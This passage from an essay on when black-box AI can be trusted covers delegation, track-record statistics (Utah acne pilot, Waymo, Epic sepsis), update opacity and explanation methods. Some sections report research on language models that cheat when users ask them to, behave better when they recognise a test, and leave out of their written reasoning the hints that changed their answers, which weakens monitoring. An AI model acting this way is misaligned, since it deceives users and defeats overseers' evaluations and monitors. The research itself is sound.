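| $8 | −$1.00 | leaves it shut | opens | leaves it shut |
| **Alice's average result** | | **$2.33** | **$2.00** | **$1.83** |

If Bob shared Alice's aims, his extra knowledge would be worth 33 cents to her. His own interests cost her 42 cents, since the last two columns average $1.92. She therefore does 9 cents better by deciding for herself.

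Suppose Bob's private gain or loss is only 50 cents. None of the decisions in the table changes, so Alice gets the full $2.33 although Bob's aims still differ from hers. But if she lets him decide about every box, he may one day find one that is certain to lose her 25 cents, and he will open it if he gains 50 cents. However small his private interest is, there is some box on which it will lead him to act against her.

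This is the idea behind the paper's main contrast. Delegating a limited task can pay even if the agent's aims are moderately wrong. Delegating everything requires near-perfect alignment: if Alice knew Bob's beliefs and aims, and on that basis preferred one option to another, Bob would have to prefer it too. Accuracy has to meet a similarly strict standard. Even if Bob shares all her aims, she should let him decide everything only if

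E_Alice[X | E_Bob[X] ≥ t] ≥ t

for every quantity X and every number t. In words, whenever she learns that Bob expects something to be worth at least a certain amount, she must come to expect at least that amount herself.

Reach, meaning the options a decision-maker has access to, can matter as much as beliefs or aims. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and aims, and each is offered one box at random from those they have access to. Alice has access to three boxes, with average values of $2, nothing and a loss of $1.67. She leaves the last one shut if it comes up, so she makes 67 cents on average. Bob also has access to boxes worth $2.50 and $5, so he averages $1.90. Greater reach can also make things worse. Knight Capital's trading software made four million bad deals in 45 minutes, which no human trader could have done.

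It is easy to miscalculate whether delegating a decision is worth the fee. In another example, the paper's scoring method recommends that Alice pay Bob $50 to decide whether to open a box that may cost her $400. Bob's decisions are worth at most about $23 to her before the fee, so she would be at least $27 better off leaving the box shut.

Applying the model to a black box is harder still, because Alice has to estimate how far Bob's aims may differ from hers, which Herrmann and colleagues recognize is more difficult when the system is opaque. A good record doesn't show that their aims match, because the Bob with a 50-cent interest makes the right decision about the first box every time Alice tests him on it. The model also takes Alice's aims as given, as Horkheimer would have pointed out. If she thinks it bad in itself for a machine to sentence people, she can count that against using one,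 but the model gives her no way to decide how much weight it should have.

### What people ask for when they can be vague

People who delegate may also have bad aims, and delegation may make it easier to act on them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this experimentally in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In the first experiment, 597 people in the United States saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents and a report of ten sixes earned 60.

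One group reported the rolls themselves. Three others had to let a simple program report for them, and each group instructed it in a different way. The shares who were honest differed greatly:

| How people reported | Honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| They told the program what to report for each roll | about 75% |
| They chose example data to train the program | about 50% |
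| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second experiment, with 801 people, let participants choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed the same pattern. Köbis and colleagues attribute this pattern to people's moral discomfort with lying. A person who cheats by writing rules has to state that a one should become a six, while a person who turns a dial towards profit can cheat without stating the lie.

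The figure for the dial needs some care because only the most extreme of its seven settings counted as honest. A person who stopped one notch short counted as a partial cheat. The main results still held when Köbis and colleagues analysed the size of the reported rolls, and when they changed the dial's labels. The sums of money were tiny, and people might behave differently if they could lose their job or reputation.

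In a later experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. By their own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than people. But the agents responded differently. Across this task and a similar one about declaring income for tax, human agents who were asked to cheat fully did so roughly 25% to 40% of the time, even though they earned more by obeying. Four language models, all since superseded, did so roughly 60% to 95% of the time. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of each request was the most effective way to reduce the models' compliance.

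These results give some experimental support to Weizenbaum's worry about responsibility, since people cheated more when they did not have to say what they wanted done. The amount of cheating depended heavily on how people gave instructions, so the results don't show that people should refuse to delegate. But institutions usually build black boxes by supplying examples or a goal, the two methods that led to the most cheating. A bank manager who would never write "turn down people from this district" may happily tell a model to minimize losses, and the model may then turn those people down. The bank could reduce the danger by making the manager write down what the model must not do, and testing whether it complies.

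### The price of refusing

Refusing to delegate can also harm people. A hospital that turns down a system more accurate than its doctors will misjudge more patients. If driverless cars crash less than people do, keeping them off the road leads to more deaths. Even where a human decision is better, it may come too late. A benefits office that has a person assess every claim may leave claimants without money for months.

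Defenders of Weizenbaum's argument can answer this reply by applying the argument narrowly, letting machines read scans but keeping people in charge of punishment, where it matters who decides and on what grounds. But human judges make mistakes and treat similar offenders differently, and a program might do so less often. Weizenbaum's argument doesn't include a limit on how much additional injustice of this kind is acceptable, so anyone who would still keep the program out of sentencing has to state one.

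Another difficulty is that a bank that refuses to use opaque models may lose customers to a competitor that uses them to decide faster and more accurately. Weizenbaum called "if I don't do it, someone else will" a thoroughly immoral position, and told computer scientists that they could and must decide for themselves what to build. He was right that a wrong act does not become acceptable because somebody else would have done it. But the bank's refusal does not protect customers who move to a competitor that judges them with an opaque model.

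A law that binds every bank solves this problem, because no bank then loses business by complying. Article 22 of the GDPR already partly does this, although its exceptions are wide. States have no authority above them that can bind them all in the same way. The University of St Andrews lecture slide *What computers shouldn’t do* includes battlefield planning among the tasks that Weizenbaum wanted to keep from computers. An army that follows his advice has to trust its enemies to do the same, or accept that it may be slower than they are.

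Even those who would not refuse to use black-box AI in general can learn from Schliesser's warning about systems that people can neither change nor give up. A bank can switch off its credit model only if it still employs people who know how to assess a loan. Schliesser fears that such skills will become scarce as machines take over the work. To preserve these skills, the bank could have its staff decide a share of applications without the model, which would cost much less than refusing to use it.

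Herrmann and colleagues give another reason for caution that doesn't depend on Weizenbaum's view of human judgment. Somebody who delegates the same small task many times can learn from the results whether it was a good idea, but the higher the stakes, the riskier it is to learn this way. Weizenbaum's example in 1972 was a programming error that had destroyed 117 high-altitude weather balloons at once the previous September. Engineers could correct that program and launch more balloons, but he warned that a similar error in a military command system could launch nuclear missiles.

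## How far a past record can be trusted

Somebody who has watched a system make the same decision many times can calculate how much its record proves. Suppose the system has handled n cases without a failure, and each case is an independent trial with the same chance p of failing. The probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that is still plausible, by the usual 95% standard, is the one at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

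(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 cases without a failure, the true failure rate may be anywhere from zero to about 3%. One failure would raise the bound to about 4.7/n, and two would raise it to about 6.3/n.

Everyone in the dispute over black boxes accepts this arithmetic. People who accept a proven record and people who demand to know why a system works disagree about what to do when there are too few past cases or when new cases differ from them.

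### Five hundred acne patients

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. Patients scan their faces with an app and fill in their medical history. The software scores the acne, picks one of eight topical medicines, and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), physicians review the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they are sent. For the next 400 patients, physicians review prescriptions weekly, after they are sent. From then on, a physician spot-checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

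If the reviewers found no mistakes among the first 100 patients, the true rate of mistakes could still be about 3%. After 500 patients without a mistake, it could still be about 0.6%, or roughly one patient in 170.

According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, physicians must agree with the system in at least 95% of cases before a pilot of this kind can apply for lighter review. With five disagreements in 100 cases, the upper bound on the true disagreement rate is about 10%. Many disagreements may be trivial, such as a choice between two creams that would work equally well, so the agreement rate is a poor measure of harm. The system must also never have missed a "hard stop", a rule that certain patients, including anyone who is pregnant or under 18, must be blocked or sent to a doctor.

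This second requirement is stricter, but few patients test it. Suppose 2% of the people who use the app are pregnant. The first 500 users would include about ten pregnant patients, and ten correct decisions leave an upper bound of 26% on the error rate. (3/n is only a rough guide for numbers this small.) A long record can therefore contain very little evidence about the patients most at risk.

The office has already reduced this problem in an older pilot, in which a company called Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions written by doctors. The system could originally move to lighter oversight after 250 prescriptions in total, so a drug that few people take might have passed after a handful. Now each group of medications needs 250 of its own, so a clean record would give a bound of 1.2% for every group.

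Whether an error rate of up to 0.6% is low enough depends on what a mistake does to the patient. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, argues that creams and gels carry little risk, with redness, dryness and peeling as the most likely side effects. If he is right, Utah can let the pilot run to find out the true rate without putting patients at much risk. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, says an AI system practising medicine alone should meet the same high standards as people, and he doubts that it can. Treating 500 patients without a mistake would not prove him wrong about treatments more dangerous than creams and gels. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the company's medical adviser says it also tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. If the system made no mistakes in those cases, the upper bound on its error rate would be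 0.03%, but only for patients who resemble the test cases.

Monthly spot checks add evidence slowly. Suppose the system writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and one of them is seriously wrong each month. A 10% sample has a one in ten chance of including it, so spot checks would take ten months on average to find such a mistake. To respond faster to severe harm, Utah requires the company to report it within 24 hours, and every prescription then goes back to a physician for review. This works if patients notice the harm and connect it with the app.

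### Counting injuries and counting deaths

Cars have far longer records, and people still struggle to learn from them how often a car will kill someone. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organization RAND, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate that they are safe. In 2013, crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles that people drove. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, one needs a clean run of

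n = 3 ÷ (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. If anybody dies, the distance grows. Kalra and Paddock calculate that researchers have to observe (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths to estimate the rate to within 20%. At the human rate, this takes 8.8 billion miles. The same formulas give much smaller numbers for more frequent events:

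| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Clean miles needed to show a rate no worse | Miles needed to know that rate to within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million |
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion |

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, almost exactly the distance that RAND calculated. Waymo estimates that they were in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas, or about 180 crashes instead of about 1,020. Chance could easily move a count of 180 by 15% in either direction, but it can't explain a gap this large. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the estimate is about 3 instead of about 58.

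*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026), an independent study, supports the result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from earlier years and found 81% fewer injury crashes. It also found 68% fewer crashes of all kinds that a person would typically report to the police, though results ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The institute could not calculate rates for Waymo's competitors because they do not publish how far their cars drive.

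Waymo does not publish a separate figure for deaths because it has not yet driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison. RAND's figure of 275 million miles assumes that nobody dies, and Waymo's cars had been in at least two fatal crashes by June 2026. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a passenger in another car. Shaban reported for NBC Bay Area that nobody blamed the Waymo. In September 2025 a motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind as it was pulling into a car park. The rider landed in front of another car and later died in hospital, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*. A third death followed in Dallas in August 2026, after the period that Waymo's figures cover. A car struck a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit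 by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

Two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles is a rate of about 0.7 per 100 million. But the upper bound is 6.3/n, or about 2.3 per 100 million, so the true rate could be below RAND's human figure or twice as high. The comparison is also rough, because RAND's figure counts deaths on all American roads, while the two crashes include one in which the Waymo was standing still. Excluding crashes that Waymo's cars did not cause would mean excluding blameless human drivers too, and would leave even fewer events to count.

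People have to infer how often driverless cars kill from more frequent events. If the cars have 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, they probably kill fewer people. This inference assumes that their serious crashes are deadly about as often as those of human drivers. It would fail for a car that avoids nearly every ordinary collision but occasionally drives into a stopped lorry at high speed. To rule this out, someone has to know how the cars fail as well as how often.

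Reading crash reports one by one helps with that. Understanding AI reviewed 78 serious crashes involving driverless Waymos between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Where the Waymo may have been partly at fault, it had usually stopped in the wrong place. In one case, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto one, and it stopped in a lane just past the entrance ramp. A driver who swerved around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. The two passengers complained only of back pain. In a crash count, this is one minor event, but an engineer would want to fix its cause before it killed somebody.

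### A good record on other roads

The 82% figure covers only city streets, because Waymo has too few freeway miles for a comparison. Applying it to freeways would ignore distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was tested on and those it handles in use.

Waymo began running its taxis on California freeways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. It stopped the following May because cars had tried to drive through construction sites, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June to correct the fault, and returned to the freeways in July. On 5 November 2026 three of its cars entered a construction zone. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars holding back traffic (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's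 driverless cars from freeways, and the company suspended paid freeway rides everywhere else.

Waymo says that the construction zone incidents involved no collisions or injuries, so they would not have shown up in a count of crashes. The department still called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they kept driving into places where people were working on the road. It also noted that the company had already taken corrective action in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The officials could see the danger without understanding the software's inner workings, but they needed to know in which situations the cars went wrong, which an overall crash rate does not show.

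An average can hide such a weakness because it depends on how often each situation comes up:

overall rate = (share of ordinary miles × rate there) + (share of unusual miles × rate there)

Suppose construction zones make up 0.1% of a fleet's miles, and its cars crash 50 times as often per mile there as elsewhere. The zones raise the overall crash rate by about 5%, which nobody would notice among ordinary fluctuations. If the company then moves to roads where such zones make up 2% of the miles, the overall rate roughly doubles, although the cars have not changed.

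The 3/n rule assumes independent trials, and the three cars in the same construction zone also show how that assumption can fail. Three human drivers would be unlikely to make the same mistake one after another, but cars that run the same software can all misread the same cones. A hundred trips past one well-marked site are therefore much weaker evidence of safety than trips past a hundred different sites.

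### The sepsis alarm that followed the doctors

A medical model also performed worse than its record suggested when conditions changed. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems, sold a model that warned doctors which patients were developing sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals used it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63.

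The model raised an alarm in 6,971 of these stays, or 18%, at an alert threshold that Epic recommended. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model caught 843 of them and missed 1,709. About one alarm in eight was right. Epic disputed the findings, but STAT News reported in October 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model, changed its definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train the new version on their own patients' data before using it.

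*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran and colleagues, 2024), a later study of the original model, suggests that the model's past record was misleading for a deeper reason than a change of hospital. Much of its apparent skill came from signs in patients' medical records that doctors already suspected sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the formal criteria for sepsis. When the researchers left out predictions made after doctors had begun to test or treat for sepsis, the AUC fell to 0.47, no better than guessing.

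London, who defends well-tested black boxes in medicine, could fairly say that nobody had tested this one in the kind of trial he wanted, which measures whether patients do better. Such a trial might have exposed the failure without any explanation of the model. But the second study found the cause by examining what the model was responding to. The model's warnings depended on the doctors' own suspicions, and such warnings are of little use at any hospital.

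### When the system itself changes

Epic's advice to retrain the model locally protects a hospital from some surprises, but it also leaves each hospital with a slightly different model that has no record of its own. The same happens whenever a company updates its product. In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, Hatherley (2025) uses the term "update opacity" for the resulting problem, in which experts cannot tell by inspection why the current version of a model gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input.

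Hatherley imagines a doctor who enters a patient's details into a diagnostic system and accepts its diagnosis. After an update, she sees a second patient whose symptoms and history are the same in every relevant way, and the system gives a different diagnosis. The newer diagnosis may be worse, because adding training data can make a model less accurate for some patients. The doctor has to choose between two versions of a system whose reasoning she cannot inspect, and she may simply go with the latest.

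An update that makes a system more accurate can still cause trouble. In an invented example, the old version is right for 90 of 100 patients and the new one for 93. The new version corrects nine of the old one's ten mistakes but gets six patients wrong whom the old version got right. A doctor who had learned when she could rely on the old version will not be on her guard for those six. Hatherley cites experiments by Bansal and colleagues (2019) in which updates made teams of people and machines perform much worse until the people had adjusted. Bansal and colleagues also proposed measuring compatibility, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new one keeps. In the example, it is 84 out of 90, or 93%.

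Hatherley concludes that neither the usual explanations nor proof of better performance removes the problem. An explanation of the current version doesn't describe what has changed, and a doctor can't learn from a better test score which of her expectations are out of date. He raises similar objections to computational reliabilism, adding that a system may be more reliable than doctors for the population as a whole but not for a particular group of patients.

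His argument is strongest for a user who gets only the new version. But the developer can run both versions on thousands of stored cases and list every patient whose diagnosis changed. Doctors could then examine the six new mistakes before the update reaches anyone. This still doesn't require knowing how the model works internally, but it finds only changes that affect the stored cases.

Updates also reduce the number of past cases that apply to the current version. Waymo pools the miles of all its software versions because dividing them would leave too few per version for statistical comparisons. It drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. If it had released a new version every month, each would have covered about 17 million miles. That is enough to measure injuries, since human drivers would have had about 64 injury crashes over that distance. But a version that drove 17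 million miles without a death could still have a death rate 16 times that of human drivers. Waymo relies on a separate safety assessment before each release, which is necessary because no version will ever drive far enough to have its own record on deaths.

### When the test changes the behaviour

Unlike aspirin and brakes, language models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 may behave better when they recognize a test. Developers now discuss this in system cards, the reports on testing that they publish with new models. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that the model showed more signs than before of recognizing evaluations.

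The 3/n rule depends on the tests resembling real use. Suppose a model does nothing harmful in 10,000 tests, which would normally put the bound at 0.03%. If it recognized 9,000 of them as tests, only the other 1,000 are evidence about its behaviour elsewhere, and the bound is 0.3%. The testers can't be sure which 1,000 those are. A model may also recognize a test without showing it in what it writes.

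More tests of the same kind do not help, because testing itself creates the difference between the test cases and real use. With a new hospital or a new road, by contrast, people can go there and collect cases. Developers can make tests harder to distinguish from real work, for instance by building them from past conversations, or they can study what the model does in actual use. Both give a better record, but they are less reassuring about actions that a model would take only in a rare situation, such as an opportunity to do serious damage unnoticed, because developers cannot wait for a few thousand such cases. They need other grounds for trust, such as evidence from inside the network or, as in METR's October review of Anthropic, the limits of what the models can do.

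### Outputs that need no record

Sometimes a system's past record is irrelevant because people can check each output. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each. It solved or made progress on 372 of them, fewer than one in ten. That low success rate doesn't count against any of the theorems, because mathematicians can check each proof.

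The Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics, reports in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable code. Lean is a language for writing proofs precisely enough that a program can verify them. Its core, a small program called the kernel, accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier results. The kernel applies the same rules whether a mathematician, a neural network or a random process wrote the steps.

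A reader who wants to rely on such a theorem still has to consider whether the kernel works correctly and whether the formal statement means what the paper claims in ordinary language. The kernel is short enough for experts to read, and mathematicians have used it on a very large number of proofs. Checking the statement requires reading it and its definitions, which is usually far less work than following the whole proof. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The kernel would reject a proof with this kind of error in its reasoning, but it would accept a valid proof of a statement that contained the error.

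The code proves the theorem, and a patient mathematician may learn from it why the theorem is true. It does not show how the model found the proof or why the model failed on thousands of other problems, but nobody needs to know this to use the result. Mathematics is thus the clearest case in which people can rely completely on a black box's output without a track record or an explanation of how the model produced it.

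Few practical decisions work like this, but part of the method applies to some of them. Utah's AI office wants fixed rules that limit what a prescribing system can do. For every prescription, a simple program can confirm that Nolla's system has chosen one of the eight permitted medicines and that the patient's stated age is at least 18. Nobody then has to estimate from 100 patients how often the system would order a forbidden medicine. But the check relies on the information it receives, so a 16-year-old who enters a false adult age will pass. A rule that keeps cars out of construction zones is harder to enforce because the car must first recognize the zone, and Waymo's cars went wrong at that step. No simple program can confirm that a cream suits a patient's skin either, so people still have to rely on the system's record for that judgement.

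### What would settle it for a particular system

People can often work out whether a record is enough before they use a system. They have to name the harm, decide what rate of it they would accept, and divide 3 by that rate to get the number of cases they need without that harm. If Utah would accept one seriously wrong acne prescription in 1,000, it needs about 3,000 patients who didn't receive one. All of them should have used the current version of the software, and somebody should have followed them for long enough to notice the harm. The state could collect that many cases if the app becomes popular, and it would then have little reason to ask how the network works. It would need more cases if it wanted the same assurance for a smaller group, such as people with darker skin.

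For a driverless car that might kill, or a language model that might do something catastrophic once, the required number of past cases is larger than anybody can collect before deciding. People have the strongest reason to ask why a system works in such situations, because only knowledge of how it fails can connect the harms they have counted with the ones they haven't seen. That knowledge may come from crash reports, simulations or studies of the network itself, and people can test how good it is. Engineers who say they understand a car's weaknesses should be able to predict what kinds of mistakes it will make in a new city before it moves there. If their predictions are no better than those of someone who knows only the car's crash rate, their explanation has added nothing.

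A bank faces a different obstacle, because it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. More years of lending would not change this, but the bank could run an experiment. Suppose the model predicts that 40% of the people it turns down would default. The bank could lend to 300 of them, chosen at random. If about 120 defaulted, the bank would know that the prediction was right to within about six percentage points, at the cost of 120 bad loans. If only 60 did, it would know that it had been refusing many good customers. The result would apply to this version of the model in that year's economy, so the bank would have to repeat the experiment after a recession or a major update.

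## Whether explanations are true and whether they help

Engineers can test their understanding of a self-driving car by predicting its mistakes, but a doctor who sees a heatmap beside a scan rarely has time to test it. She relies on others having checked whether the heatmap describes what the network did, and whether doctors make better decisions when they see it. The two checks can give different results, because an accurate heatmap may be useless to a busy doctor, and an inaccurate one may happen to draw her attention to a real tumour.

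### Heatmaps from a scrambled network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a simple way to catch a false explanation. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, so if someone replaces them with random numbers, a heatmap that really explains the output should change completely. The researchers, who were at Google, randomized the weights of image classifiers one layer at a time, starting from the output, and made new heatmaps at each step.

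Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, kept producing almost the same pictures as the network was randomized. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no trained network, produced similar ones. Two other methods passed the test: Grad-CAM and the plain gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. Integrated Gradients, which adds up such gradients, was harder to judge. After much of the network was random, people could still make out the bird in the photograph, but the pixels the method marked as important no longer matched the original ones, a change that anyone judging by eye could have missed.

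Later work narrowed the problem. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every tested method that leaves a network's gradients unmodified responds to scrambling. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows that layer-wise relevance propagation, which had exposed the copyright tag in the horse photographs, also kept the outline of a bird after heavy scrambling. The paper presents an adjusted version that removes much of the outline.

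The network's reliance on the copyright tag was a real fault, so a method that fails the scrambling test can still raise a useful suspicion if someone checks it by changing the input. Passing the test doesn't prove much either, because a heatmap may change with the weights and still give the wrong idea of what the network would do with a different picture.

### What an attribution can't tell an applicant

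SHAP, one of the most widely used explanation methods, gives each fact about a case a number called an attribution. Its users like it partly because it has two tidy mathematical properties. It is complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output for a comparison group:

Σ attributions = f(x) − average of f over the comparison group

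It is also linear. If a model adds up a separate effect for each fact, each fact's attribution depends only on its own effect. Integrated Gradients has both properties too.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that such methods can fail to show how the output would change if a fact changed, which is what people most often want to know. An invented example with a single fact, income, shows why. A woman earns £30,000, and the comparison group is two people who earn £10,000 and £60,000.

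| Income | Risk score from model A | Risk score from model B |
|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| £30,000 (hers) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| £31,000 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| £60,000 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| **Attribution to her income** | **+0.20** | **+0.20** |

Both models give the comparison group an average of 0.50, so both attribute +0.20 to her income. But a pay rise of £1,000 would lower her risk score in model A and raise it in model B. She can't tell from the attribution which model produced her score.

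The theorem generalizes this. Suppose somebody wants to know which of two behaviours a model shows near a particular case, and looks only at the attributions. However they interpret the numbers, in the worst case

chance of recognizing behaviour A + chance of recognizing behaviour B ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so nobody can guarantee doing better than a coin.

The result covers only methods that are complete and linear, which leaves out LIME and the plain gradient. It also requires that the fact can vary continuously and that the comparison group includes cases outside the range of changes the person is asking about. The model must come from a family flexible enough to behave one way near the case and another way further off. Neural networks are flexible enough, but a simple weighted sum is not, and attributions describe it correctly. The theorem concerns the worst case, so attributions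 might be more reliable for the networks that people actually train.

Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tried the methods on small networks that they had trained on eight standard datasets. They tested whether the explanations could show if raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The image tests covered only single pixels, so a heatmap could still be right about a larger patch.

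A more reliable way to find out what would happen if a fact changed is to change it and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to test whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, as long as the model's output can't change too abruptly. Counterfactual explanations take far fewer runs to check. If a bank tells an applicant that she would have got the loan with £2,000 less debt, one run of the model is enough to check whether that is true.

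### Reasoning that a model writes down

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and readers may take this text as an explanation of the answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether the text includes what actually changed the answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. If a model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the change, and a complete account of the reasoning would include it.

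There were six types of hint, including a claim that an expert favours a certain answer and an answer key hidden in the question's formatting. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length does not indicate completeness.

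Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the hint was acknowledged in the reasoning in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it depended little on a model's size.

These figures may exaggerate how quickly models have improved. When Young retested DeepSeek-R1, he got 74.8%, almost twice the rate from 2025. His hints were more explicit, he counted more kinds of statement as an acknowledgement, and the provider may have updated the model. When he scored the same 10,276 cases by a different method, the overall rate rose to 82.6%. Comparing models within his study is safer. DeepSeek's newer model acknowledged hints more often than R1 did in that study, so some improvement is likely, at least in that family.

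How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They acknowledged 79.4% of hints from supposedly stolen answer keys, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer. Someone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning may therefore notice blatant cheating but miss subtler influences on the answer.

Most users see only the final answer, which is much less informative than the reasoning. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts referred to the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. If a bank used such a model, an auditor who could read the full reasoning might learn what had influenced a refusal, but a customer who saw only the answer would not.

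In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested models in a setting closer to how people now use them, as agents that look things up. In one scenario, a user asks about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model also sees text that reveals the user's politics. The same text appears either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, such as a search of the user's email. It may state the user's preference or only imply it. Among answers that matched the preference, Gema and colleagues measured how often the model's reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user.

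All 15 open-weight models recorded that decision less often when the information came through a tool or when they had to infer the preference. The rate was lower with a tool than with a message by 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and by 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably reduce this difference. The 2025 test put its hints in the question itself, so it would have missed this weakness. Neither Young nor Gema and colleagues tested the strongest closed models, and the rates vary too much between models to assume that theirs are similar.

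Incomplete reasoning can still be useful for monitoring a model. Suppose a bank's model refuses 1,000 applicants, and in 100 cases the refusal depended on the applicant's birthplace. If the model's reasoning mentions birthplace in 70% of those cases, an auditor finds 70 of them, and 30 remain among the other 930 refusals, or about 3%. If it mentions birthplace in only 25%, 75 remain among 975, or about 8%. Either way, the auditor has good reason to investigate a refusal when the reasoning mentions birthplace. But the bank can't use reasoning that omits birthplace to prove to an applicant that hers played no part.

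### Doctors and a deliberately biased model

Even a true explanation helps only if people can use it. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 American hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

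Each clinician first assessed two patients without AI, and on average they were right 73.0% of the time. They then assessed six more with a model's predictions. For three of these patients, the model was a standard one. For the other three, Jabbour and colleagues had deliberately biased it. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps. The table gives the change in accuracy from the baseline, in percentage points:

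| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model did far more harm than the standard model did good, and the heatmaps barely reduced that harm. Jabbour and colleagues estimated the improvement at 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the heatmaps may have helped somewhat or made things slightly worse, but they very probably didn't undo the damage. The apparent benefit of heatmaps with the standard model is also small enough to be due to chance.

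The heatmaps did show signs of the bias. One biased model predicted pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in these patients. To detect the bias, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, realize that bone density reveals age, and conclude that the model was guessing from age. The researchers who found the copyright tag had an easier task than a clinician with one patient, because they were looking for faults and could compare many pictures and edit them.

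### Why the studies disagree

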